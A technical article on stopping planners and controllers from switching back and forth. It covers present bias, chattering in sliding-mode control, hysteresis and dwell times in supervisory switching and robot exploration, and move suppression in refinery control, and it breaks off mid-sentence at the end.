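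With the parcel, the sophisticated planner reasons backwards from the deadline. On day 4 it would wait, because waiting one day costs 14.5 and sending immediately costs 15. On day 3 it would send the parcel, because waiting would mean a two-day delay, which costs $4.5+3+10=17.5$. On day 2 it would wait, knowing that it would send on day 3, and on day 1 it would send. So on day 0 it waits, and it sends the parcel on day 1.

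| Planner | Day the parcel goes | Actual bill |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5 | 25 |
| Sophisticated | 1 | 13 |
| Precommitted on day 0 | 1 | 13 |
| No present bias | 0 | 10 |

The precommitted planner's cost is still 3 too high, because its one decision has the same bias as all the others. Sophistication does not always help either. He and Zhou cite a result showing that when the reward is immediate, a sophisticated agent takes it too early and does worse in the long run than a naive one.

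On the flood plain, foresight alone doesn't help. A sophisticated government knows that it will build the levees, and so do the owners. Only a binding commitment, such as a law against building there, gets the better result. With a moving window, foresight changes the problem. Cohen and Elliott point out that a planner working out tomorrow's decision must look as far ahead as tomorrow's window extends, and that repeating this reasoning for each later decision extends the window into the distant future.

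People do pay to bind themselves. Strotz took his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up the interest he could have earned on the earlier payments. He thought commitment was not more common because people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will also pay to keep their options open. A commitment can still allow for new information. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* notes that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as it fixes them in advance.

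### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Suitable remedies |
|---|---|
| Ties or random search | a fixed rule for breaking ties; a longer search that starts from the incumbent plan |
| Noisy estimates | combining readings over time; a margin or waiting time before switching |
| Real news, with the cost of switching left out | a charge for changes |
| Present bias | consistent weights; earlier deadlines; commitment |
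| Promises that others rely on | a binding rule with its exceptions stated in advance |
| A moving window | a fixed end date; a longer window; a score that rewards early arrival |

Deadlines work best when they divide the job. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with two projects to finish in a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both, and finishing the course is worth 16. She counts future effort and rewards at half their value. She does no project in the first week, planning to do one in each of the others. In the second week, she counts the effort of leaving both until the third week as 5.5 and the effort of doing one each week as 6, so she waits. In the third week, doing both takes 9 and the reward counts as only 8, so she drops the course. If the teacher requires one project by the end of the second week, she no longer has the option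 of leaving both until the end, and she finishes. For large plans, finding the right options to remove can be very hard. Tang and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. The same is true of finding the smallest set of rewards that would keep the planner going.

A margin suits noise because estimation errors have a typical size, and the margin can be set just above it. It does not cure procrastination. If the margin favors the current action, which is waiting, it delays the parcel further. If it favors the current plan, it acts as a weak commitment that holds only while waiting looks better by less than the margin. A margin of 1 would get the parcel sent on day 1, since waiting looks better by only 0.5. But if sending cost 20 instead of 10, waiting would look better by 5.5, and the same margin would fail. A margin of 6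 would hold the plan, but it would also block every useful change worth less than 6.

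## Stopping rapid switching in relay and sliding-mode controllers

A relay controller, such as a household thermostat, selects one of two outputs at every measurement. Suppose a room warms by 3 degrees an hour with the heater on and cools by 1 degree an hour with it off. A thermostat that turns the heater on below 20 degrees and off above 20 will run it a quarter of the time, because $3 \times \tfrac14 = 1 \times \tfrac34$. If colder weather changes both rates to 2 degrees an hour, the heater will run half the time. The thermostat holds the temperature in both cases without measuring the weather, but it must keep switching the heater on and off.

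Sliding-mode control extends this idea to systems with several variables. As Cortés (2009) explains in *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems*, the designer picks a surface in the space of possible states on which the system is easy to stabilise, then designs a controller on each side that steers the state towards it. Take a cart with position error $e$, velocity $\dot e$ and acceleration $u + d$, where $u$ is the controller's push and $d$ is an unknown disturbance such as wind. A common choice is the surface $s = 0$, with

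$$s = \dot e + c\,e$$

On this surface $\dot e = -c\,e$, so the error shrinks exponentially. With $c = 2$ per second, it halves every 0.35 seconds. If the controller sets $u = -c\,\dot e - K\,\mathrm{sign}(s)$, then

$$\dot s = d - K\,\mathrm{sign}(s)$$

As long as $|d| \le L < K$, the push outweighs the disturbance, and $|s|$ falls by at least $K - L$ per second until it reaches zero, which takes at most $|s(0)|/(K-L)$ seconds. If switching is infinitely fast, $s$ then stays at zero. The designer needs to know the bound $L$ but doesn't need to measure the disturbance.

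Real controllers cannot switch infinitely fast. In *The Bode Plots for Sliding-Mode Control Design*, Pérez-Ventura (2025) attributes this to factors such as sampling, delays, and slow motors and sensors. The state crosses the surface before the controller reacts, then crosses back, which produces chattering. Chattering can wear out mechanical parts, overheat power electronics and, in extreme cases, damage a structure through resonance.

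### The size and speed of the ripple

The equation for $s$ also describes a system with a single variable:

$$\dot x = u + d, \qquad u = -K\,\mathrm{sign}(x)$$

Suppose $K = 1$ and the controller measures $x$ every $T = 0.01$ seconds, holding its output constant between measurements. With no disturbance, each step moves $x$ by 0.01. From 0.104, $x$ falls to 0.004 in ten steps and then alternates between −0.006 and 0.004 forever. The ripple is $KT = 0.01$ from top to bottom and repeats every two samples, or 50 times a second.

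With $d = 0.5$, $x$ falls by 0.005 in a step when it is positive and rises by 0.015 when it is negative. It now cycles through 0.004, −0.001, 0.014 and 0.009, so the ripple is 0.015 high and repeats 25 times a second. The control averages −0.5 over the cycle, which exactly cancels the disturbance, although, as with the thermostat, neither of the relay's two outputs would do so alone.

Sampling twice as often halves this ripple, but it does little about a slow motor. Suppose the motor passes each command through two successive lags, each with time constant $\mu$. Engineers estimate the resulting oscillation by treating it as a sine wave. The relay puts out a square wave, whose main sine component has amplitude $4K/\pi$. To keep itself going, the oscillation must arrive back at the relay half a cycle late. The integration from $u$ to $x$ accounts for a quarter of a cycle, so each lag must add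 an eighth, which happens at a frequency of $1/\mu$ radians per second. At that frequency the two lags together halve the signal, and the integration multiplies it by $\mu$. The amplitude is therefore

$$A = \frac{4K}{\pi}\cdot\frac12\cdot\mu = \frac{2K\mu}{\pi}$$

With $K = 1$ and $\mu = 0.05$ seconds, $x$ swings by 0.032 to either side of zero about three times a second, no matter how fast the controller samples.

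Pérez-Ventura tested the formula in a simulation with $K = 5$ and the same lag. The predicted amplitude was 0.159, and the simulated amplitude was 0.166. A constant disturbance also moved the centre of the ripple away from zero. For a disturbance of 1, the predicted shift was 0.05 and the simulated shift was 0.045. For a disturbance of 3, they were 0.15 and 0.115, so the predicted shift was less accurate for the larger disturbance.

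### Replacing the jump with a slope

The simplest remedy is a boundary layer, a band around the surface in which the control changes gradually:

$$u = \begin{cases} -Kx/\varepsilon & \text{if } |x| \le \varepsilon\\ -K\,\mathrm{sign}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the width of the layer on each side of zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $d = 0.5$, the sampled system inside the layer follows

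$$x_{k+1} = x_k + 0.01\,(0.5 - 20x_k) = 0.8\,x_k + 0.005$$

The chattering stops. The control settles at −0.5 and $x$ at 0.025. The state $x$ can't settle at zero, because the control would be zero there and nothing would oppose the disturbance.

In general the remaining error is $\varepsilon d/K$, so a thinner layer reduces it. But a thin layer has a steep slope, which behaves much like a jump. With two motor lags, the loop is stable only if $K/\varepsilon$ is below $2/\mu$, ignoring the sampling delay. For $\mu = 0.05$, the layer must be wider than 0.025, so a layer of 0.05 works but one of 0.01 would oscillate. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (2026), a simulation study of drones, also warns in general terms that a boundary layer reduces switching but does not by itself stabilize a system with sampling, motor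 lag and limited thrust.

Muñoz-Vázquez and Sánchez-Torres (2026), in *A Fair Comparison of Sliding-Mode and Immersion-and-Invariance Observers*, calculated how much a boundary layer reduces control energy in a simulated motor-driven pendulum whose velocity was estimated by a sliding-mode method. At 1,000 samples a second, the layer cut the energy by a factor of 1.75 or 2.90, depending on the controller's gains, and left the tracking error practically unchanged. At 10,000 samples a second, the factors were 1.44 and 1.76, because faster sampling had already removed part of the chattering.

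### The super-twisting algorithm

The control theorist Arie Levant published an algorithm in 1993 that has a continuous output and, in theory, leaves no error:

$$u = -k_1|x|^{1/2}\,\mathrm{sign}(x) + v, \qquad \dot v = -k_2\,\mathrm{sign}(x)$$

The sign function still jumps, but in the first equation a square root that shrinks to zero with $x$ multiplies it, and in the second it sets only the rate at which $v$ changes. The term $v$ falls while $x$ is positive and rises while $x$ is negative, so it settles only when it cancels the disturbance. With $d = 0.5$, $v$ ends at −0.5 and $x$ at exactly 0, whereas the boundary layer left an error of 0.025.

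The relay needs a bound on the size of the disturbance, whereas super-twisting needs a bound $\Delta$ on how fast the disturbance changes, so the disturbance can be any size but cannot jump. A common choice of gains is $k_1 = 1.5\sqrt{\Delta}$ and $k_2 = 1.1\Delta$. For example, the disturbance $0.5\sin 2t$ changes by at most 1 per second, so $\Delta = 1$, $k_1 = 1.5$ and $k_2 = 1.1$.

*Robust Constrained Optimization via Sliding Mode Control* (2026) lists the super-twisting algorithm's chattering as "None", which is true of the ideal equations but not with a slow motor. The algorithm's square-root term becomes infinitely steep at zero, so it causes the same problem as a very thin boundary layer. The control theorist Vadim Utkin gave examples in which super-twisting produced a larger ripple than the plain relay it was meant to improve on.

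Pérez Ventura and Fridman (2017), in *Is It Reasonable to Substitute Discontinuous SMC by Continuous HOSMC?*, confirmed Utkin's objection and worked out when it applies. The relay's ripple is proportional to $\mu$ and that of super-twisting to $\mu^2$, so super-twisting gains more from a faster motor. For a disturbance of size at most $\delta$, with gains chosen to keep the ripple small, the two are equal at

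$$\mu^* = 0.125\,\frac{\delta}{\Delta}$$

and super-twisting has the smaller ripple only if the motor is faster than that. For a sine-wave disturbance, $\mu^*$ is about 2% of the wave's period. Their simulations with a disturbance of $\sin 10t$, using the common gains, show the change:

| Motor time constant | Relay, deviation of $x$ | Super-twisting, deviation of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.169 | 0.866 |
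| 0.01 s | 0.0136 | 0.0130 |
| 0.001 s | 0.0011 | 0.00009 |

With the slowest motor, super-twisting was about five times worse, and with the fastest it was more than ten times better.

They also compared the oscillation's average power, which is half the square of the product of its amplitude and frequency. For the relay, this power does not depend on the motor's speed, because a faster motor reduces the amplitude and raises the frequency by the same factor. In one of Utkin's examples, the relay's average power stayed at 927 for every motor they tried, while super-twisting's fell from 1,152 to 288 when the time constant was halved from 0.2 to 0.1 seconds. An engineer who measures only the amplitude could therefore overestimate how much a faster motor improves a relay controller.

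### Chattering from the numerical method

In the sampled system with no disturbance and no lag, nothing physical causes the ripple. It comes from computing the control as $-\mathrm{sign}(x_k)$, from the current measurement, and then holding it for a whole step. Acary and Brogliato (2009), in *Implicit Euler numerical simulations of sliding mode systems*, showed that using the sign of the next value removes it:

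$$x_{k+1} = x_k - T s, \qquad s \in \mathrm{sgn}(x_{k+1})$$

Here $\mathrm{sgn}(0)$ stands for the whole interval from −1 to 1. The method is called implicit because $x_{k+1}$ appears in both equations, but the controller can solve them from $x_k$ alone. If $|x_k| > T$, it takes a full step as before. If $|x_k| \le T$, the only solution is $x_{k+1} = 0$ with $s = x_k/T$. Starting from 0.004, the ordinary relay overshoots to −0.006, while the implicit one applies a push of −0.4, lands on zero and stays there. Acary and Brogliato proved that this works for any step length, so the controller doesn't need to sample fast to avoid chattering.

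They present the method as an alternative to boundary layers, which in their view destroy the switching character of the control, but in this simple system the difference is small. Seeber and Andritsch (2024), in *Proper Implicit Discretization of the Super-Twisting Controller*, point out that the implicit relay can be written as a saturation function, which for $K = 1$ is a boundary layer of width $T$. The sampling step sets the width, so the designer has nothing to tune. With $d = 0.5$, the remaining error is $dT = 0.005$, a fifth of the earlier 0.025. But the slope is also five times as steep, at 100, which exceeds the limit of 40 for the motor lag of 0.05 seconds. On that motor the implicit relay would oscillate almost as widely as the ordinary one, because implicit discretisation removes only the chattering caused by the calculation, not the chattering caused by the motor's lag.

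Combining it with super-twisting reduces the error much further. If the disturbance is never larger than $W$ and never changes faster than $L$, the implicit relay keeps $|x|$ within $WT$, and Seeber and Andritsch's version of super-twisting keeps it within $LT^2$. For $0.5\sin 2t$, these bounds are 0.005 and 0.0001. Seeber and Andritsch also proved that no controller working from the same samples can guarantee an error bound smaller than $LT^2$, because the disturbance can always change after the last measurement.

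*Implicit discretization of PID-like sliding-mode control with third-order output accuracy* (Zapf, Andritsch and colleagues, 2026) extends this to systems like the cart, where the control sets an acceleration. An earlier implicit version avoided chattering in simulations but came to rest at an offset of $T^2d$ under a constant disturbance, because it ignored the disturbance when predicting the next position. The new controller uses the measured velocities to reconstruct the average disturbance over the previous interval, and it completely rejects a constant disturbance after a finite number of steps. The proof assumes noise-free measurements and a motor that responds instantly.

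### A dispute over two motors

Two teams tested super-twisting on hardware in 2026 and disagreed about whether correct tuning prevents chattering. Both used it to estimate a motor's velocity from position readings and compared it with immersion and invariance, a smooth method that estimates the motor's friction as it runs. Cervantes-Pérez and colleagues had reported heavy chattering with super-twisting. Muñoz-Vázquez and Sánchez-Torres replied that the gains in that experiment were 22 to 105 times higher than the standard rule allows.

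They then applied the rule to a \$60 geared motor at 500 samples a second. The integrated squared tracking error averaged 0.00118 over four runs with super-twisting and 0.00246 over three runs with the smooth method. They heard no chattering. About 3.6% of the control signal's energy lay near the highest frequency the sampling could produce, and they argue that the motor winding and the 131:1 gearbox filtered out this energy before it reached the shaft.

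In *A Response to the Reply Presented in "A Fair Comparison..."*, Cervantes-Pérez, Santibáñez and colleagues (2026) used the same rule on their own pendulum, at 1,000 samples a second. The rule requires a bound on the disturbance, which they set at 32.4. When they changed the movement the pendulum had to follow, the disturbance exceeded the bound, the tracking error developed an offset, and chattering appeared in the control signal. They raised the bound to 35, 40 and finally 100. The highest setting nearly removed the offset but made the chattering much worse.

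The two results are compatible. The pendulum's direct-drive motor has no gearbox to absorb the switching, and neither team ran its controller on the other's machine. The experiments show only that the tuning rule can be enough on a motor that filters out fast switching, but not on every motor. Cervantes-Pérez and colleagues used the plain sign function throughout, so their test doesn't show how much a boundary layer would have helped.

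### What carries over to planners

A planner that always serves the longer of two queues behaves like a relay. Serving one queue soon makes it shorter than the other, and the planner switches again. If each switch takes time, the planner can lose much of its capacity to switching. Old information makes the swings larger, just as a slow motor does. If the queue lengths reach the planner an hour late, it will keep serving the wrong queue for about an hour after the other becomes longer, even if it replans every minute.

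A relay keeps switching because it always pushes its system back to the point where the choice changes. The robot on the depot track soon stopped switching because its progress broke the tie. An engineer who finds a planner alternating between two actions should therefore check whether carrying out one makes the other more attractive.

Blending often does not work in planning. A boundary layer can blend control inputs because a weaker push is still a valid input. Planners can likewise blend some quantities, such as a vehicle's speed or each project's share of a budget. But a robot that gives equal weight to the left and right depots stands still, and one that averages a path to the left of a pillar with a path to the right drives into the pillar.

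When the choices can't be mixed, the planner has to limit switching between them instead. *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space* (2019) gives a vehicle one mode for heading to the goal and another for following the edge of an obstacle. It prevents chattering with hysteresis, so the vehicle enters and leaves a mode at different places. *N-dimensional Convex Obstacle Avoidance using Hybrid Feedback Control* (2024) explains that without a gap between those places, measurement noise alone can make a robot switch modes repeatedly while it stands still. Its design keeps successive switching points a minimum distance apart, so noise smaller than that distance cannot cause a switch back.

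## Requiring a margin or a waiting time before switching

Suppose the earlier room, which warms by 3 degrees an hour and cools by 1, gets a thermostat that turns the heater on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5. The heater now runs for 20 minutes and stays off for an hour. The gap between the two set points reduces the switching to one cycle every 80 minutes, but it lets the temperature drift half a degree to either side of 20.

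Hysteresis works the same way for goals, modes and whole controllers. If $\hat V_i$ is the estimated value of the incumbent and $\hat V_j$ that of the best alternative, the planner switches only when

$$\hat V_j > \hat V_i + h$$

where $h$ is the margin. A dwell time instead blocks every switch for a set period, whatever the advantage.

### How large the margin should be

Suppose two options have equal value. At each replan the planner estimates both afresh, and the error in the difference between the estimates is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, independently of earlier errors. With no margin, each of the 49 replans after the first has an even chance of reversing the choice, so 50 replans produce 24.5 switches on average. With a margin $h$, the planner switches only when the error favours the other option by more than $h$, so the expected number of switches is $49\,\Phi(-h/s)$.

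| Margin | Expected switches in 50 replans, equal options | Chance per replan of accepting a real gain of $2s$ | Chance per replan of accepting a real gain of $4s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.5 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| $1s$ | 7.8 | 84% | 99.9% |
| $2s$ | 1.1 | 50% | 98% |
| $3s$ | 0.07 | 16% | 84% |

With a margin of $3s$, needless switches nearly disappear, and a gain of $4s$ still triggers a switch within two replans 97% of the time. A gain of $2s$ takes about six replans on average, a delay that is negligible for a drone that replans ten times a second but serious for a firm that replans every quarter.

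Noise can cause more switches when there are more options. With ten equally good options, any of nine rivals could beat the incumbent by luck, so the expected number of switches with a margin of $3s$ could be up to nine times as high as with two options, or about 0.6 in 50 replans.

Averaging several readings allows a smaller margin. The average of the last four has half the error of a single reading, so a margin of $1.5s$ protects as well at any one replan as $3s$ did without averaging. A gain of $2s$ then has an 84% chance of passing once all four readings include it, compared with 16% per replan without averaging. Averaging slightly delays switching when the gain is large. The first reading after a gain of $4s$ moves the average by only $1s$, which passes 16% of the time, and the second reading raises that to 84%.

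A dwell time delays switches whether they are prompted by noise or by new information. If the planner must keep each choice for ten replans, it can switch at most four times in 50. With equal options and no margin, noise causes all four switches 95% of the time. If important information arrives just after a switch, the planner may be unable to act on it for up to ten replans, however large the gain. A dwell time is therefore better for limiting how often the system switches than for filtering out bad estimates.

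### Choosing among controllers

Engineers worked out much of the theory for machines whose behaviour they knew only roughly. They build several controllers, each suited to one possible model of the machine, and let a supervisor choose among them. The supervisor adds up the squared errors in each model's predictions of the machine's output. The model with the lowest total is probably the closest to the real machine, so the supervisor uses the controller designed for it.

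In *Applications of hysteresis switching in parameter adaptive control*, Morse, Mayne and Goodwin (1992) re-examined a 1988 hysteresis rule for such choices and applied it to several families of adaptive controllers. The supervisor replaces the current controller only when that controller's total exceeds the lowest total by $h$. Morse (1995) explains in *Control Using Logic-Based Switching* that switching stops after a finite time if every total approaches a finite or infinite limit and at least one total stays bounded however the supervisor switches.

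When the totals can only grow, a controller's total rises by at least $h$ during each spell of use, because the supervisor picks the controller when its total is the lowest and drops it when its total is $h$ above the lowest. Suppose the right model's total never exceeds 10 and $h = 2$. A controller whose total has passed 10 can never be the lowest again, so each controller gets at most six spells.

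This argument fails under persistent noise, because even the right model keeps making errors and its total error grows without limit. The supervisor can give older errors less weight, but then the totals can fall as well as rise, and Morse notes that the switching may never stop.

Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, studied a version that compares ratios. The supervisor switches from controller $i$ to controller $j$ when

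$$(1+h)\,\mu_j \le \mu_i$$

where $\mu$ is a controller's error score. Multiplying all the scores by the same number changes nothing, so the rule is scale-independent. For $m$ controllers, the number of switches between times $t_0$ and $t$ satisfies

$$N(t,t_0) \le 1 + m + \frac{m}{\log(1+h)}\,\log\frac{\bar\mu_\ell(t)}{\min_p \bar\mu_p(t_0)}$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the score multiplied by a common factor that makes every score positive and increasing, and $\ell$ can be any controller, so the one with the lowest final score gives the tightest bound. Suppose there are four controllers and the lowest final score is ten times the lowest starting score. The supervisor can then switch at most 27 times with $h = 0.5$ and at most 18 times with $h = 1$. The proof resembles the argument above, except that a controller's score must now grow by a factor of at least $1+h$ before the supervisor can pick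 it again.

The bound grows with $m$, so it is useless when the number of possible models is unlimited. Hespanha and colleagues therefore divide the models into groups, give each group the score of its best member, and apply the margin only between groups, so that $m$ becomes the number of groups. A robot with hundreds of possible destinations could do the same by grouping them into regions.

### When stable controllers make an unstable system

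Switching can do worse than waste effort. Suppose a machine has two errors, $x$ and $y$. At each step, controller A replaces $(x, y)$ with $(2y, 0)$, and controller B replaces it with $(0, 2x)$. Starting from $(1,1)$, A alone produces $(2,0)$ and then $(0,0)$. B alone produces $(0,2)$ and then $(0,0)$. Either one removes all error in two steps. Alternating between them produces

$$(1,1) \to (2,0) \to (0,4) \to (8,0) \to (0,16)$$

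and the error doubles at every step. Each controller enlarges one error before it removes it, and the switch always comes between the two. Plans can have the same trouble if they start by making matters worse, like emptying a cupboard in order to rearrange it.

A dwell time of two steps fully solves the problem in this example. But Hespanha and colleagues warn that under a fixed dwell time, a badly chosen controller may do unacceptable damage before the supervisor is allowed to replace it. In some nonlinear systems, the state can grow to infinity within that time.

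Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, relaxed the requirement. They limit the number of switches in every interval from $\tau$ to $t$:

$$N(t,\tau) \le N_0 + \frac{t-\tau}{\tau_D}$$

$\tau_D$ is the average dwell time, and $N_0$ allows short bursts of switching. With $N_0 = 3$ and $\tau_D = 10$ seconds, the supervisor can switch three times within one second but no more than nine times in any minute. This suits news that arrives in bursts, such as several road closures after a storm. Hespanha and Morse proved that, under mild conditions, switching among a family of stable linear controllers gives a stable system for any $N_0$ if $\tau_D$ is long enough.

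They also showed that the ratio rule can keep to such a limit without a timer, even when noise prevents the switching from ever stopping. If old squared errors fade at a rate $2\lambda$, then

$$\tau_D = \frac{\log(1+h)}{2\lambda m}$$

For four controllers, $h = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.01$ per second, an old error loses half its weight every 35 seconds and $\tau_D$ is about 5 seconds. Raising $h$ to 1 increases $\tau_D$ to 8.7 seconds, and halving $\lambda$ doubles it. More noise raises $N_0$ but leaves $\tau_D$ unchanged. The designer can therefore slow switching with a larger margin or a longer memory.

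Morse points out that the time a supervisor needs to work out the best choice also keeps it from switching infinitely fast, which reduces the need for hysteresis to some extent.

### Robots that choose their own goals

A robot exploring a building usually heads for a frontier, a boundary between mapped and unmapped space. Every scan changes the map and the frontiers' scores, so the top-ranked frontier can change many times on the way. *SAFARI* (2026), a planner for inspection robots, scores each frontier by how much remains to observe around it and, optionally, how far away it is. A new frontier replaces the current one only if its score is higher by a set margin.

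*VORL-EXPLORE* (2026) applies hysteresis to switching between two control modes. Each robot in a team can follow a planner's route or react directly to its surroundings, and a small learned model scores how reliable the planned route currently is. Two thresholds and a dwell time reduce how often the robot switches. If it still switches too often or stops making progress, it makes a short manoeuvre to break the symmetry and then resumes normal operation.

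A robot that keeps its goal until it arrives can waste a trip, because its sensors may have already mapped the area from a distance. *MEF-Explore* (Pongsirijinda, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the timing of new goals so that robots don't receive too many in a short period but don't always have to reach one before getting the next. On real robots, the system explored 21% faster than the baseline, but it also shared maps and scored frontiers differently, so the timing rule may account for only part of the gain.

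*TASG-Explore* (2026) gives an idea of how much goal switching can slow exploration. Its planner first lays out a path through large unexplored regions and then adds nearby viewpoints along it. When the planner instead mixed the two kinds of target, the robot kept switching between exploring new regions and filling in small gaps, and exploration took 22% longer in one test scene.

*Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a switching threshold directly. A simulated humanoid robot chooses between control policies, such as a precise one and one that withstands pushes better. Fifty times a second, it estimates how likely each policy is to keep it upright and reach the target. The threshold cut switches by 94%, from 31.34 to 1.85 per episode, and the tracking error hardly changed. Since the extra switches had so little effect on accuracy, the case for removing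 them has to rest on other problems, such as wear or jerky movement.

The humanoid's threshold applies to an accumulated advantage. At each check, the robot adds the rival policy's current advantage to a running total, which never falls below zero, and switches when the total passes a limit. If the limit were 2, a steady advantage of 0.1 would pass it in just over 0.4 seconds, whereas a plain margin of 2 would block that advantage forever if there were no noise. A single spike of 1 would not push the running total past the limit, and later readings in favour of the current policy would reduce the total again. The method is therefore good at detecting small gains that last. However, noise can still push the total past the limit when two policies are equally good, so the limit has to allow for noise too.

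### Howard's rule for accepting a new plan

Under Howard's threshold rule, a robot accepts a new plan only if

$$c_{\text{new}} + S_{\text{switch}} \le c_{\text{cur}} - \Delta$$

where $c_{\text{new}}$ and $c_{\text{cur}}$ are the estimated costs of the new and current plans, $S_{\text{switch}}$ is the cost of computing and coordinating the change, and $\Delta$ is the smallest improvement worth having. Howard suggests 1–2% of the cost of the whole task for $\Delta$. If the current plan costs 200, a switch costs 4 and $\Delta$ is 3, the new plan must cost 193 or less.

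After changing plans, the robot carries out the first few steps of the new plan before it reconsiders. Howard also caps the number of changes in a given period. Once the robot reaches the cap, it keeps its plan until something clearly changes. Three things can override the commitment: a predicted breach of a safety limit, a new observation that alters the costs, or a gain several times larger than $\Delta$. If the last exception requires a gain of three times $\Delta$, the robot can switch to a plan that costs 187 or less despite the commitment.

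$S_{\text{switch}}$ accounts for a real loss, while $\Delta$ has to allow for errors in the estimates, and a percentage of the task's cost may be a poor guide to the size of those errors. Suppose the error in the difference between the two plans has a standard deviation of 5. An equally good plan then appears to have a cost at least 7 lower at 8% of replans, which causes about four needless changes in 50 replans. Reducing that number to 0.07 would require a $\Delta$ of 11, or 5.5% of the task's cost.

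The cap limits the damage from a badly chosen $\Delta$, but it counts good and bad changes alike. If the cap is two and noise triggers two changes, a real but moderate improvement has to wait until the next period. Howard also offers the option of a larger $\Delta$ for older plans. This is harder to defend, because the remaining cost already reflects any progress and the information behind an old plan is more likely to be out of date. Howard did not test the rule, so the support for it comes from its logic and from results for similar thresholds.

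### Where margins and waiting times fail

A fixed margin can become too small or too large when the noise changes. Suppose an engineer sets a margin of 3 when $s = 1$. If dust on the camera raises $s$ to 3, the margin is only as large as $s$, and the robot makes about eight needless switches in 50 replans. If a better sensor instead cuts $s$ to 0.25, the margin blocks almost every switch that would gain 2, even though that gain is now eight times the size of the error.

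The planner can set the margin to a multiple of its current estimate of $s$. It is safer to estimate $s$ from replans during quiet periods than from every recent swing in the scores, because real news also causes swings and would raise the margin just when the planner needs to respond.

A ratio rule's margin grows with the errors if they are proportional to the scores, as they are for many distance sensors. The rule fails when scores are near zero, because even a large percentage of a tiny score is a tiny margin. Hespanha and colleagues can rule out chattering only if the scores stay above some positive number, and Hespanha and Morse ensure this by adding a small constant to each score.

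**The robot keeps a poor goal.** A margin makes the robot more likely to keep its first choice, even when that choice is wrong. If one goal is better by $1s$, a robot that chooses from a single reading picks the wrong one 16% of the time. With a margin of $3s$, it has a 2.3% chance of correcting the mistake at each replan, so the correction takes 44 replans on average. If the error comes from a fault in the map, it will be the same every time and the robot may never switch. Averaging nine independent readings before the first choice would cut the chance of a wrong first choice to 0.1%.

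Some robots give up a goal when they stop making progress. *Vision-Language Grounded Semantic Navigation for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) describes a robot that starts a recovery or chooses a new target if it has moved less than 0.3 metres in 45 seconds. This test detects a robot stuck against a chair but can miss one that drives in circles.

A new choice also has to account for why the old one failed. *WildOS* (2026) compared its search robot with one that had no memory, on a route with a dead end. The robot without memory swung left and right at the dead end, turned back, saw the blocked path again and kept choosing it until a person moved the robot. A larger margin would not have given it a record that the path was blocked. The WildOS robot removed the dead end from its list of places to explore and found the longer way round by itself.

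A robot that sees a person step into its path should not wait for its dwell time to end or for another plan to score 3 points higher. The safety check must be separate from the score comparison and able to overrule it, and a command to stop needs the same priority.

But a noisy safety check can cause churn again. Ye and colleagues let their humanoid bypass the accumulated total only after its current policy has failed several safety checks in a row. Suppose each check has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm. At 50 checks a second, that is one false alarm a second on average. Requiring three in a row reduces this to about one every 42 minutes and delays a real response by only 0.04 seconds. If even that delay is too long, the robot can brake at the first alarm and apply the margin and the dwell time only to the decision to start moving again.

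## Charging for changes in the planner's objective

Adding a penalty for change to the planner's objective lets the planner weigh it against the other terms and choose a smaller change, whereas a margin only allows or blocks a switch. When the penalty applies to a controller's adjustments to its inputs, engineers call it move suppression.

### Move suppression in refineries

*Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) traces the method to the engineer Charles Cutler, who outlined it in a 1969 thesis proposal. Cutler first tried it in 1973, when a strike kept him inside Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months. He was in charge of the catalytic cracking department, so he did not need permission. Cutler and his colleague Ramaker presented the method publicly in 1979, and most of the larger refineries still use it.

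The controller predicts an output, such as a temperature, and plans a series of changes $\Delta u$ to an input, such as a valve opening. For one output and one input, it minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{P} (\hat y_{t+j} - r_{t+j})^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} (\Delta u_{t+j})^2$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted output, $r$ the target, $P$ the number of steps predicted and $M$ the number of moves planned. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty on moves. Qin and Badgwell (2003) explain in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* that this penalty makes the moves smaller and the controller less sensitive to model errors.

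It also stops the controller from making large moves for small gains when two outputs respond almost identically to the inputs. Suppose opening valve 1 of a distillation column by one unit warms two neighbouring trays by 1 degree each, while opening valve 2 by one unit warms the upper tray by 1 degree and the lower by 0.9. If the upper tray is 0.1 degrees too cold and the lower one is right, correcting this exactly requires closing valve 1 by 0.9 units and opening valve 2 by 1 unit. A sensor error of 0.1 degrees could cause the same moves.

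With several inputs and outputs, the best single set of moves is

$$\Delta u = (G^{\mathsf T}G + \lambda I)^{-1}G^{\mathsf T}e$$

where $G$ holds the effect of each valve on each tray and $e$ the errors. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the valves open by only 0.002 and 0.05 units, and each tray ends about 0.05 degrees off. But if both trays are 1 degree too cold, the same controller corrects the upper one almost completely and the lower one by 95%. The charge mostly blocks the moves that would cost a lot and achieve little.

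Several of the industrial controllers that Qin and Badgwell surveyed avoid abrupt moves without penalising the moves themselves. The surveyed products had more than 4,600 applications by 1999. Some set a gradual path from the current output to the target and penalise departures from it. Another lets the output return along any path inside a narrowing funnel, so the controller does nothing if a disturbance brings the output back early. A controller that follows a fixed path would push the output away from its target to get back on schedule.

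### One weight, noise and news

The simplest case has one input that shifts the output by exactly the same amount, and a controller that looks one step ahead. If the error is $e$ and the move is $m$, the controller minimises

$$(e-m)^2 + Lm^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $m = e/(1+L)$. With $L = 3$, the controller makes a quarter of the correction at each step.

Suppose the target is really constant, but each reading of it has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. A controller with no charge copies every reading, so each move is the difference between two readings and has variance $2\sigma^2$. With a charge, the controller moves a fraction $\alpha = 1/(1+L)$ of the way to each reading. Its position then varies with variance $\alpha\sigma^2/(2-\alpha)$, and its moves with variance

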